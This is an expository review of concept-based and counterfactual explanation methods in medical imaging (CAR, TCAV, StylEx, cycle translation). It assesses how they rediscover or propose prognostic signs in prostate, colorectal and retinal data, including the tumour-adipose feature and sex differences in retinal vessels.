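A CAV relies on one flat boundary to separate the activations of images with a concept from those without it. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue that there is no reason to expect such a boundary, because the network wasn't trained to separate the concept. For instance, low-grade carcinoma might look different in lobular and ductal tumours, so its activations might form two separate clusters.

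Their example is a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows, with stripes as the concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, with tigers near $(0,0)$, zebras near $(1,1)$, lions near $(1,0)$ and cows near $(0,1)$. A line can cut off any one corner of this square, so the network can tell the four animals apart. But no line separates the striped tigers and zebras from the lions and cows. The centre of the square is halfway between tiger and zebra and halfway between lion and cow, so it would have to be on both sides of the line.

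Crabbé and van der Schaar instead ask which examples lie nearby. Take $n$ images that show the concept (the set $P_C$) and $n$ that don't (the set $N$). For a point $a$ in the layer's activations, they define the concept density

$$\rho_C(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in P_C}\kappa\big(a,f_l(x)\big)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in N}\kappa\big(a,f_l(x)\big).$$

The kernel $\kappa$ measures how close two points are. A common choice is $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them, so the kernel is 1 when the points coincide and close to 0 when they are far apart. With one example of each animal at the corners of the square, a new tiger photograph at $(0.1,0.1)$ has an average closeness of 0.59 to the striped animals and 0.44 to the others. The density is the difference, 0.15, and because it is positive the photograph counts as striped. A lion at $(0.9,0.1)$ has a density of −0.15, so it counts as not striped.

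Computing the distance to every example is slow when there are many, so Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier, which uses the same kernel but keeps only the examples that help determine the boundary. The concept activation region (CAR) is the set of points that this classifier assigns to the concept. It can have a curved boundary or consist of several pieces.

Because a region has no single direction along which to move an image, Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with a TCAR score, the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. Unlike the TCAV score, which uses the gradient of the class score, the TCAR score doesn't use the class score. If a network represented stripes clearly but didn't use them to classify the animal, the TCAR score for zebras would still be high. A high TCAR score therefore shows that the concept is present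 in the activations, but only suggests that the output depends on it.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds. On unseen examples, the curved boundaries identified concepts substantially more accurately than flat ones, especially in later layers. They also compared each score with the true share of a class's examples that show the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates that share and TCAV was designed to measure something else. Still, TCAV linked yellow wings to the American crow, which is hard to defend however the score is interpreted.

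### The prostate grades

Crabbé and van der Schaar also claim that a network rediscovered the grading system for prostate cancer on its own. They used records of 171,942 American men with prostate cancer that had not spread to distant organs. The network used a man's age, a blood test, the clinical stage and two Gleason scores to predict whether he would die of the cancer. The Gleason scores are a pathologist's ratings of the main growth patterns in the tumour, and doctors combine them into a grade from 1 to 5.

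For each grade, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a classifier on the network's activations for 250 men with that grade and 250 without it. The classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate on other patients. Higher grades were associated with predicted death from the cancer, and the Gleason scores were the most important inputs for telling the grades apart. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had implicitly identified the grades, which were not among its inputs.

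This result is much weaker than it sounds, because the study used no images and the grade follows from two of the five inputs by a fixed rule. Gleason scores of 3 and 4, in that order, give grade 2, while 4 and 3 give grade 3. The network received both numbers and only had to keep them distinct. Fitting the same classifiers to the raw inputs, or to the activations of an untrained network, would show how much the training contributed. Crabbé and van der Schaar also used a linear kernel here, which gives the same flat boundary as a CAV, so the result doesn't support curved regions either.

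They argue that a scientific model should be consistent with established knowledge as well as accurate on new data. They offer the prostate case as an example of checking for that consistency, which is a more modest aim than discovery, and it works reasonably well as a check. A convincing rediscovery would have required a network trained only on tissue images and deaths to learn something like the Gleason patterns.

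### A survival model for colon cancer

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) at Google and the Medical University of Graz trained a network in this way. They used H&E slides from patients in Graz with stage II or III colorectal cancer, and the label was how long each patient lived before dying of the cancer. No stain reveals this, and it cannot be calculated from the inputs as the prostate grade can. Better predictions would be useful because chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small subset of stage II patients and can have serious side effects.

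One network outlined the tumour on each slide. A second took 16 random patches per patient from the outlined areas, averaged their activations and produced a risk score $f(X_i)$ from patient $i$'s slides $X_i$. Wulczyn and colleagues didn't tell it which patches mattered or what to look for. Training maximised the Cox partial likelihood,

$$\prod_{i\ \text{who died}}\frac{e^{f(X_i)}}{\sum_{j:\,T_j\ge T_i}e^{f(X_j)}},$$

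where $T_i$ is the time at which patient $i$ died or left the study. Each factor compares one patient who died of the cancer with everyone still under observation at that moment. Suppose three patients remain, with scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the first one dies. The factor is $e/(e+2)\approx 0.58$. With three equal scores it would be $1/3$, so the network gains by giving higher scores to patients who die sooner.

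Wulczyn and colleagues developed the model on 3,652 patients. Its AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 on 1,239 other patients from the same period and 0.69 on 738 patients from later years. Adding its score to nine standard items, such as age, grade and depth of invasion, raised the AUC over the items alone by 0.055 in the first group and 0.038 in the second. These gains are modest, but they show that the slides held information that was not in the standard items. The nine items explained only 18% of the variation in the model's risk scores.

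### A cluster instead of a CAV

To explain the rest, Wulczyn and colleagues used clusters of patches. Their concept is therefore a cluster and not a CAV. Nobody collected examples of it in advance or computed a gradient. They proceeded as follows:

1. Pass 100,000 tumour patches through another network, which had learned to judge the similarity of ordinary photographs, and record its activations.
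2. Sort the patches into 200 clusters with $k$-means, an algorithm that assigns each patch to the nearest of $k$ centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
3. For each patient, compute the percentage of tumour patches in each cluster.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the survival model's risk score from these percentages.

The 200 percentages accounted for 73% of the variation in risk scores in the first group of patients and 80% in the second. Ten selected clusters accounted for 57% and 61%.

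This regression is weaker evidence of dependence than a sensitivity score. The clusters came from a different network, and the regression only shows that patients with many patches of a certain kind tend to get high scores, which might be due to something else those patients share. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore also ran the survival model on individual patches. Patches in cluster 72 had an average score of 2.76, well above the 0.97 of the next cluster. Patches that showed tumour growing into vessels, a known sign of poor prognosis, averaged 1.03. These results make it much more likely that the model was responding to something in the patches themselves.

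Pathologists who reviewed examples of cluster 72 saw small clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to a substantial amount of fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named this the tumour-adipose feature (TAF). The percentage of patches with TAF predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole survival model, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68 in the two groups. Another of the ten selected clusters consisted of out-of-focus regions, which were linked to lower risk in the first group of patients.

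Much of the fat around the bowel lies beyond its muscle wall, so TAF might only show that a tumour has grown deep, which doctors already record when they stage the cancer. Wulczyn and colleagues repeated the analysis within a single depth category, T3, and TAF still predicted survival. This is fairly good evidence that TAF reflects more than depth, although tumours within T3 can still differ in depth. The paper also lists other possible explanations, including obesity and the shape of the tumour's edge.

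At this point, TAF was only a candidate finding. Wulczyn and colleagues had done an exploratory cluster analysis after running the model on both validation groups. All the patients came from one institution, and the percentages came from software.

### Teaching pathologists to see it

A cluster is of little use to pathologists unless they can recognise it. Wulczyn and colleagues showed five people 50 examples of TAF and let them practise on 50 more patches with feedback. The participants then classified 200 new patches, half of which the algorithm had assigned to the cluster. The two pathologists agreed with the algorithm on 87% and 90.5% of the patches. The other three, who weren't anatomic pathologists, agreed slightly more often on average, at 90%, 93% and 95.5%. All five participants were co-authors of the study.

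This test shows only that people can reproduce the cluster, not that the cluster matters to patients. But it was a necessary step, which Gamble and colleagues didn't take with their fatty clusters. Pathologists described those clusters but didn't learn to recognise them in new patches.

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, then tested TAF on new patients without using the model. Two pathologists at a hospital in Monza, Italy, studied the examples and calibrated their judgement on local cases. They then examined all the tumour slides of 258 patients under a microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. For each patient, they rated TAF as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several places) or widespread, and settled disagreements together.

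The analysis used hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, patients in one group die at twice the rate of those in the comparison group. The figures below are adjusted for cancer stage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| TAF rating | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent (comparison group) | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
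| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |
| Multifocal or widespread, against the rest | 94 | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |

The last row is the main comparison, which L'Imperio and colleagues had specified in advance. It was significant for death from any cause ($p=0.02$) but not for death from the cancer ($p=0.07$). The second result is more relevant because the original survival model had been trained to predict death from the cancer.

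Widespread TAF was a better predictor and was associated with both outcomes, even when L'Imperio and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, grade and several other items, though the result for death from the cancer was then only just significant ($p=0.047$). They had planned to compare different amounts of TAF after seeing pilot data from 200 cases. They describe the association as quantity-dependent, but the results in the table look more like a threshold effect, since patients with unifocal or multifocal TAF did no worse than patients without any. The groups are too small to show which description is right.

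The intervals are wide because only 36 deaths within eight years were attributed to the cancer, 16 among the 63 patients with widespread TAF and 20 among the 195 others. L'Imperio and colleagues note that more cancer deaths may have gone uncounted because of missing documentation. The result for death from any cause is more precise because it rests on 123 deaths, but it is also more open to confounding. For example, obesity might put more fat near the tumour and could also shorten lives through heart disease, and the researchers did not adjust for body weight.

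The pathologists' initial ratings agreed in 72% of cases across the four categories, and in 90% on whether TAF was widespread. The 90% agreement corresponds to a $\kappa$ of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pathologists already report routinely whether tumour has grown into vessels, and L'Imperio and colleagues cite $\kappa$ values of 0.23 to 0.28 for that judgement on the same stain. The two pathologists had trained together, though, so others might agree less.

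At least the association between widespread TAF and survival meets the standard for a validated finding, because the patients came from another country and the measurement didn't rely on the model. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) calls this the first demonstration, to Google's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. That seems fair if "learn" means recognising a useful pattern, though the finding hasn't yet explained why patients with widespread TAF die sooner.

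The colon cancer work used a similar explanation method to that of Gamble and colleagues in breast cancer. Both used clusters from an image-similarity network and blinded pathologists, and both found fatty clusters with a consistent prediction. The colon cancer researchers went further by teaching people the pattern and counting it in new patients. The same could be done more quickly for the breast clusters, because it wouldn't require years of waiting for survival data. A pathologist could estimate the amount of fat around tumours with known receptor status and check for an association.

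### A pattern that pathologists had also found

At about the same time, pathologists in Augsburg described a similar pattern without help from a model. They called it SARIFA, for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas". It requires tumour cells to touch fat cells at the tumour's advancing edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues compared the two patterns in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024). Their team included Wulczyn and L'Imperio, so the comparison wasn't an independent check on TAF.

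They examined the patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published. They saw direct contact between tumour and fat in all 25 of the most typical TAF patches, in about two thirds of the 175 TAF patches overall, and in none of the 125 patches outside the cluster. The TAF patches without direct contact often had a strip of other tissue between the two. In some, only mucus touched the fat, and a few showed inflammation or nerve tissue that resembled tumour.

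This is probably the best evidence that TAF is more than a quirk of one model, because two groups found nearly the same pattern in different ways. It also weakens the claim that finding the pattern required machine learning, since experienced pathologists noticed it with a microscope.

Reitsam and colleagues also tried to find out which part of TAF matters. Among 138 colorectal cancers without direct contact between tumour and fat, 45 had tumour close to fat, and survival in these patients was not significantly worse than in the rest. They take this as a sign that direct contact matters rather than closeness. The evidence is thin, because overall survival was somewhat shorter in the 45 ($p=0.22$) and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group this small. But the analysis does show a limit of clusters, since TAF combines direct contact and mere closeness. A sparse autoencoder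 might separate them.

Reitsam and colleagues also looked for a biological explanation. Two genes involved in handling fat, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were more active in cancers with TAF, and high activity went with worse outcomes in most comparisons. However, fat cells also use these genes, and the measurements came from whole tissue samples, so a sample with more fat could show higher activity even if the tumour cells behaved no differently. Measuring the genes separately in tumour cells and fat cells would settle this, and Reitsam and colleagues recommend methods that record where in the tissue each gene is active.

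Other work on colorectal cancer gives TAF some support. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found that the cluster most strongly linked to spread to the lymph nodes contained fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells. The match with TAF is loose, since Reitsam and colleagues found direct contact between tumour and fat in only 11 of 35 published patches from this study. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis, concludes that such contact predicts worse outcomes. It supports TAF only indirectly, because it pools retrospective studies of a feature defined by pathologists. Neither TAF nor the pathologists' feature has yet been tested prospectively, with pathologists scoring new patients and then waiting for the outcome. In 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of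 no tissue biomarker first discovered by deep learning that had entered routine practice.

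## Eye photographs: from testing known lesions to proposing new signs

Like a stained tumour slide, a photograph of the back of the eye holds more information than doctors can read from it. It shows the retina, the only part of the central nervous system that doctors can observe directly without surgery. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 study in which Poplin and colleagues' network predicted people's sex, smoking status and blood pressure from retinal photographs. Eye doctors can't tell a patient's sex from the retina, so the network probably used signs they didn't know about. This makes the retina a natural place to look for discoveries, but when Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on a retinal network, they chose a task that doctors already perform.

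### Lesions that define the grade

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 by looking for particular lesions. At level 1, the only lesions should be microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls. At level 4, fragile new vessels have usually begun to grow.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that predicts this grade and discussed the results with a doctor. Their concepts were signs that doctors use for grading, such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment. For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the relevant signs and low for one that doctors don't use to diagnose this level. The low score makes the test more informative than those in the heart and breast cancer studies, which had no irrelevant concept. Laser scars are an odd sign to include, though, because they come from treating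 advanced retinopathy. They therefore reveal an earlier diagnosis, much as a chest drain reveals a collapsed lung.

For level 1, some scores did not match what doctors look for. A category of aneurysms labelled HMA scored fairly high, although it is a sign of a higher grade and appeared more often in level 2 photographs. Kim and colleagues connect this with the network's frequent mistake of grading level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV could help experts understand and fix such errors.

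The TCAV score for level 1 doesn't by itself explain the error. A positive sensitivity score means that more HMA would raise the network's score for level 1, which on its own would make the network mistake level 2 eyes for level 1, the opposite of the error it made. HMA may have raised the score for level 2 even more, but the TCAV scores for level 1 can't show that. The HMA direction might also have partly represented ordinary microaneurysms, since CAVs can capture a correlated feature. Kim and colleagues don't report changing the network as the doctor suggested, so we don't know whether this would have reduced the errors.

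Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, compared TCAV with a concept bottleneck model on the same kind of grading. They used six lesions as concepts: microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates (yellow deposits of fat), soft exudates (pale, fluffy patches), new vessels, and abnormal small vessels within the retina (IRMA). For each lesion, they trained CAVs on 45 photographs with it and 45 without it, and redrew the second group 20 times. They also balanced the other lesions between the two groups, so that a CAV for haemorrhages would be less likely to represent lesions that usually accompany them.

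The ordinary network used for TCAV could learn from four datasets with more than 42,000 graded photographs. Only one of these datasets, FGADR, had both grades and marks for all six lesions, so the six-concept bottleneck model could learn only from its 1,842 photographs. A second bottleneck model used only the four most common lesions, so it could learn from three more datasets. In the table below, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies at the five levels.

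| Model | Accuracy, four datasets | Balanced accuracy, four datasets | Accuracy, FGADR | Balanced accuracy, FGADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.2% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck, four concepts | 71.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Bottleneck, six concepts | 24.8% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Six concepts, corrected in all photographs | – | – | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Six concepts, corrected in misgraded photographs | – | – | 64.6% | 69.4% |

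Plain accuracy is misleading here because about 68% of the photographs in the four datasets show eyes without retinopathy. A program that always predicted level 0 would be nearly as accurate as the four-concept model.

The last two rows give the results after Storås and Sundgaard corrected the model's concepts. Correcting every wrong concept helped only a little. The larger gain, to 69.4%, came from correcting concepts only in the photographs the model had graded wrongly. A doctor would have to know the right grade already to choose those photographs, so this figure overstates the benefit in a clinic. Storås and Sundgaard conclude that TCAV offers the best trade-off for now, because few datasets have the lesion marks that a bottleneck model needs.

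The TCAV rankings mostly matched the grading rules. Microaneurysms came first at level 1 and new vessels at level 4. But IRMA, which doctors mainly associate with level 3, came first at level 2. Storås and Sundgaard looked through the photographs and found IRMA in several at level 2, so the network may have learned what was in the data. Kim and colleagues' HMA result, where the surprising concept also belonged to a higher grade than the one under test, might have a similar explanation.

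All these results are rediscoveries, as expected, because doctors had assigned the grades by looking for the same lesions. A discovery is more likely when the label doesn't come from the photograph.

### Turning a diseased eye into a healthy one

Diabetic macular oedema is a swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina, and a leading cause of preventable blindness. Doctors diagnose it with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a three-dimensional scan that shows the thickness of the retina. Scanners are expensive, so screening programmes often use photographs. Because a flat photograph doesn't show thickness, doctors have to look for hard exudates instead, which are an unreliable sign of swelling.

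Earlier researchers had trained two networks of the same design to detect oedema in eye photographs. The network trained on labels from doctors who had read the photographs reached an AUC of 0.74, while the one trained on labels from doctors who had read OCT scans of the same eyes reached 0.85. The photographs therefore seemed to contain a sign that doctors had missed. In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) looked for this sign.

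They first looked for where the information was by cutting circles of different sizes from the photographs and retraining the network on each size. Most of it was around the fovea, the centre of the macula, but this didn't show what was different there. They couldn't use a CAV to find out, because nobody knew which concept to collect examples of.

Their solution was to generate counterfactual images, which show how the same eye might look if it belonged to the other class. They trained two networks together, one to remove oedema from a photograph ($R$) and one to add it ($A$). Two further networks tried to tell the altered photographs from real ones, which pushed $R$ and $A$ to produce realistic results. Realism isn't enough, because $R$ could turn every diseased eye into the same convincing healthy eye. The training objective therefore included a penalty for failing to recover the original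 photograph,

$$L_{\text{cycle}}=\mathbb{E}_x\lVert A(R(x))-x\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}_y\lVert R(A(y))-y\rVert_1 ,$$

where $x$ is a photograph with oedema, $y$ is one without, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the differences between pixels. If $R$ removes the oedema and $A$ puts it back, the result should be the original eye.

A CAV test takes a named concept and produces a number, whereas this method takes two groups of photographs and produces pictures that someone has to describe. Another difference is that $R$ and $A$ learned from the photographs without using the classifier, so their pictures show how the two groups differ, which isn't necessarily what the classifier relies on. Narayanaswamy and colleagues kept the classifier out of training because $R$ and $A$ might otherwise have learned to add hidden signals for it.

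They then used the classifier to check the translation. If the translation swapped the two groups perfectly, the classifier's AUC should fall from 0.85 to 0.15. On 200 photographs, the AUC dropped after one translation and kept falling as they repeated it, up to four times. Repeating it also made faint changes visible to people. Adding oedema consistently added hard exudates, as expected, and brightened the area around the fovea. Removing oedema darkened that area. The fovea is normally a small pit, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues believe the darkening accentuates it, which would make sense if swelling fills the pit in.

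To test the idea without the translated pictures, they drew 10 concentric circles around the fovea in each photograph and calculated the average red, green and blue values inside each one. They trained two simple classifiers on these 30 numbers.

| Information used | AUC, linear classifier | AUC, small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Colours around the fovea | 0.724 | 0.763 |
| Presence of hard exudates | 0.741 | 0.741 |
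| Both | 0.814 | 0.822 |
| Original network, cropped photographs | – | 0.847 |

The colours clearly add information beyond the exudates, and the two together predict oedema almost as well as the original network. This is good evidence that colour around the fovea helps to predict oedema in these photographs. It is weaker evidence for the brightening in particular, because the 30 numbers could capture other colour patterns. The researchers also calculated these AUCs on the photographs they had used to develop the method, not on the 1,033 they had set aside for testing.

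Colour in a retinal photograph also varies with the camera, the flash, cloudiness in the lens and the patient's pigmentation. If any of these differed between patients with and without oedema, the colours could help the classifier even if they didn't reflect any swelling. I therefore count the link with colour as validated only within this dataset, and the flattened pit as a candidate finding. A simple test of both would use photographs from another clinic, with the same circles and an OCT scan of each eye.

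### One attribute at a time

Translation changes everything that distinguishes the two classes at once. In the oedema pictures, exudates and brightness changed together, so the drop in AUC doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers at Google developed a method called StylEx that changes attributes one by one. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied it to retinal photographs, photographs of the front of the eye, and chest X-rays:

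1. Train a classifier and then leave it unchanged.
2. Train an encoder that turns an image into a list of "style" numbers, and a generator that rebuilds the image from them. The rebuilt image has to look realistic, resemble the original and get a similar prediction from the classifier.
3. Raise and lower each style number separately, and keep the numbers that change the prediction most.
4. Show experts images with each of the remaining attributes increased and decreased, and ask them what changed and why it might help the classifier.

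Because the classifier helps to train the generator, the style numbers are more likely to include faint signs that the classifier uses. Lang and colleagues rank them by how often they matter. Let $p$ be the classifier's predicted probability, $G$ the generator and $s$ the style numbers of an image. For the style number $i$, with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, they calculate the share of images in which

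$$\big|\,p(G(s\pm c\,\sigma_i e_i))-p(G(s))\,\big|>0.15 ,$$

where $e_i$ means that only this number changes and $c$ is a fixed factor. Suppose the prediction rises by 0.30, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.02 in four photographs. The share is $3/4$. A TCAV score counts every positive change, however small, so the same four rises would give a score of 1. The StylEx ranking also measures the effect of a visible change to an image instead of a tiny step in the activations.

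The experts were machine-learning engineers and social scientists, joined by an ophthalmologist for the eye photographs and a radiologist for the X-rays. The table lists some of the attributes they discussed, with grades in this report's terms.

| Prediction (AUC) | Change that raised it | Panel's explanation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract (0.87) | Spokes in the lens | Known sign | Rediscovery |
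| Smoker (0.71) | Wider retinal veins | Known association | Rediscovery |
| High blood pressure (0.78) | Narrower retinal arteries | Known association | Rediscovery |
| Low haemoglobin (0.79) | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Known association | Rediscovery |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Sex and age affect both | Probable confounding |
| High blood sugar (0.70) | Paler eyelid margins | Possible disease of the eyelid's oil glands | Candidate finding |
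| High blood sugar | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Sickest patients had left the programme | Probable selection effect |
| Male sex (0.94) | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Short-sightedness or pigmentation in this dataset | Candidate finding, doubtful |
| Abnormal X-ray (0.97) | Darker image | Portable machines, used for sicker patients | Probable confounding |
| Black patient (0.96) | Lower collarbones | Position during the X-ray | Probable confounding |

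The known associations are better rediscoveries than those in retinopathy grading, because smokers aren't defined by the width of their retinal veins and StylEx wasn't given a list of concepts. It could have returned nothing that a doctor recognised. Other methods that don't require named concepts have had similar results so far. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues conclude in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* that software trained to flag unusual features can find established retinal biomarkers, but they still describe finding new ones as a possibility.

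The eyeliner is a clear case of confounding. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner, so a network can use eyeliner to predict low haemoglobin. Lang and colleagues had prepared for this by training the classifier to predict other variables, such as sex and age. When they increased the eyeliner, the predicted probability that the patient was female rose too. This check is easy and useful, but it only covers confounders that someone recorded.

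The pale ring around the cornea shows how the choice of patients can mislead. Both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age, so a thicker ring should have raised the prediction, but it lowered it. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

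The researchers did check the explanation for the collarbones. Hospital staff often X-ray bedridden patients from the front with a portable machine, which makes the collarbones appear higher. The panel expected more of these images among Black patients, who have higher hospitalisation rates in the United States. Higher collarbones should then have made the network more likely to predict that a patient was Black, but they made it less likely. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary of the paper, report that these images made up a smaller share of Black patients' X-rays than of other patients' in this dataset, which fits the result. So the network's predictions may have depended on how the X-ray was taken.

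These cases also show a weakness of expert panels. People who know a field well can often explain a result whichever way it goes, as this panel did twice when an attribute had the opposite effect to the one expected. Their explanation is much more useful when it also predicts something else about the data, as with the collarbones. Even describing an attribute can be difficult. The paper explains the darker X-rays as overexposure in one place and underexposure in another, and Lang and colleagues say that the experts could see some attributes but could not describe them clearly.

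Lang and colleagues also stress that their method wasn't designed to establish causes. Lang and Cole-Lewis write that the experts sorted the attributes into four categories: known, known but worth further statistical study, new, and probably confounded or biased. To reduce the problems they found, Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for the two kinds of chest X-ray and, in future studies, asking patients to remove make-up.

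The paler eyelid margins are the most interesting candidate finding. People with diabetes more often have disease of the glands along the eyelid, which might explain the colour. But the panel also listed medicines, irritants, hygiene and make-up as possible causes. The classifier is weak, with an AUC of 0.70, below the minimum of about 0.8 that Lang and colleagues aimed for in the classifiers they explained. They didn't measure eyelid colour in real photographs. A study could do this in patients whose blood sugar is known, and also record their make-up and medicines.

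The evidence about sex is harder to interpret. More visible vessels beneath the retina made the model more likely to predict "male", which Lang and colleagues call the opposite of what earlier research suggested. Yet their discussion cites greater pigmentation in women, which may be the same attribute described in reverse, as further evidence of sex differences in this layer. Short-sightedness and pigmentation could both affect how visible the vessels are.

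Other counterfactual images of the retina also call for caution. *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* used a generator to show how a person's OCT scan would look if they were of the opposite sex. A conventional study of the same British cohort had found that the nerve fibre layer was thinner in men, but the generated scans showed it as thicker in men. Newer generators can produce retinal images that experts consider realistic, according to *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*. But a realistic image can still show a difference in the wrong direction, so researchers need to measure the difference in real eyes.

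### Fourteen hypotheses about male and female eyes

Delavari and colleagues built their method around such measurements. They use explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which they then test on photographs that were not used to train the network. They chose sex as a test case because labels for it are easy to obtain, not because a retinal test for sex is needed.

Their work had four phases. In the first, they trained a network on photographs from a public dataset and a hospital in Vancouver. They excluded eyes with any visible disease so that the network couldn't rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. The network was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.66 on unseen photographs from the public dataset and 0.73 on those from Vancouver. A control network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

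In the second phase, Delavari and colleagues looked at saliency maps and at photographs altered by activation maximisation, which adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". Unlike translation, this method uses the classifier directly, but it has no generator to keep the results realistic. The "male" versions gained tube-like structures that resembled blood vessels, and the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, stood out more. The researchers turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses, each with a measurement and a predicted direction.

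The third phase tested all 14 hypotheses on 100 new photographs from Vancouver, and the fourth retested nine of them on another 400. In the table, the effect size is the difference between the male and female averages, divided by the standard deviation. The p-values are corrected for testing nine hypotheses.

| Hypothesis about male eyes | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | p-value, 400 photographs |
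|---|---|---|---|
| More nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| More vessel coverage, upper quadrant near the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| More vessel coverage, lower quadrant near the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
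| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| More vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Five hypotheses survived. The larger optic disc did not, although it had looked convincing in the first 100 photographs ($p<0.0001$). Every effect shrank in the larger sample, as one would expect when researchers keep only the strongest results from a small one. Had Delavari and colleagues stopped after the third phase, they would have reported several differences that probably don't exist, and exaggerated the others. (Ten of the 14 hypotheses had p-values below 0.05 in the third phase. The paper counts nine, and the tenth, on vessels in the macula, is missing from the retest.)

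Other safeguards were that male and female patients in the two test sets didn't differ significantly in age, and that the researchers scaled lengths and areas by the distance between the optic disc and the fovea to allow for differences in the camera's field of view. But the p-values match one-sided tests. These are defensible because the researchers had fixed the directions in advance, though with two-sided tests only nodes, branches and the darker area would stay below 0.05. The 500 photographs also came from about 370 patients, so some showed the same person, while a standard t-test assumes that all the photographs are independent.

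Three of the five results also overlap, because nodes, branches and length all describe the same network of vessels, which a program traced in each photograph. Pigmentation could influence all three, since such a program may find more vessels where they stand out better against the background. The datasets didn't record ethnicity. Pigmentation could also affect the darker area around the disc, and Lang and colleagues' panel had suspected it when discussing sex differences beneath the retina.

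The differences are also small. With an effect size of 0.30, a random male eye would have more nodes than a random female eye only about 58% of the time. Still, Delavari and colleagues showed that people can learn to do somewhat better. They asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise to pick the male eye from pairs of photographs. Before training, both groups were right about 52% of the time. After 15 minutes of explanation and practice, both reached 66%. This is about as well as the network did on the public dataset, since an AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly.

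This resembles the training that pathologists received for the tumour-adipose feature, but it is harder to tell what these participants learned. Their training combined descriptions of the new signs with 50 practice pairs and immediate feedback, so they might have picked up other differences from the feedback alone. A group that practised without the descriptions would have shown how much the descriptions contributed.

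The vessel differences qualify as a validated finding, although the new photographs came from a hospital that had also supplied training data, so a test elsewhere would be valuable. The darker area around the disc in men has some independent support. Yamashita and colleagues had already compared about 40 measurements of retinal photographs without using a network's explanations. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school students* summarises their results in young adults, which included higher green and blue intensities in women, consistent with a darker area in men. The darker area is therefore closer to a rediscovery than to a new sign.

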